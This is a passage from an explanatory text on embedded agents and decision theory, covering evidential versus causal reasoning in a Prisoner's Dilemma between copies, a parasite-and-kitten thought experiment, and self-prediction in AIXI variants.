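To calculate the value of cooperating, the embedded agent considers only the universes in which it cooperates. In 80% of these, by weight, the opponent cooperates too, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. An agent with separate models would expect the opponent to cooperate half the time whatever it did, so it would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, and would defect. With these payoffs, the embedded agent cooperates whenever it thinks the opponent is more than 75% likely to make the same choice.

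Because both choices may come from the same program, the agent's choice is evidence about the opponent's, even though it doesn't cause it. Philosophers call choosing on the basis of such evidence *evidential decision theory*. Its main rival, *causal decision theory*, counts only what an action would bring about. Meulemans and colleagues argue that similar agents are common, for instance because developers deploy many copies of one model. They also point out that a universe whose agents share a program is simpler to describe, so it starts with a higher weight.

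Evidence of this kind can also mislead an agent. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a parasite that makes people unwell and attracts them to cats. Someone offers you a kitten to pet. Petting it would be pleasant, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite, so you would refuse if you followed evidential decision theory. This is hard to accept, because refusing wouldn't cure anyone.

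Embedded agents must also be able to predict their own actions. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that uses a single universal predictor for both its actions and its observations. Even in a world that just repeats each action back to the agent, the predictor fails to learn this pattern for some sequences of actions. No program could generate those sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever produce one. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem with reflective oracles or a similar device of their own. They prove that an embedded agent's predictions become accurate as long as the agent initially assigns some probability to the true universe, including itself.

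An action can also be evidence about what the agent will do later. Suppose the translator's reliable policy accepts 80% of leaflets and the unreliable one accepts 20%. If the translator counts its own acceptance as evidence, the weight of the reliable policy rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when it considers accepting. The predicted probability of finishing is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, so accepting is worth 8.2 instead of 5.5, and the translator accepts. Wyeth points out that the 2023 paper on Self-AIXI is inconsistent about whether to update the self-model this way, though the update was probably intended. The update helps the translator because it would in fact finish. If Procrastinate reasoned like this, she would take her own agreement as a sign that she was reliable, but the student would still get no review.
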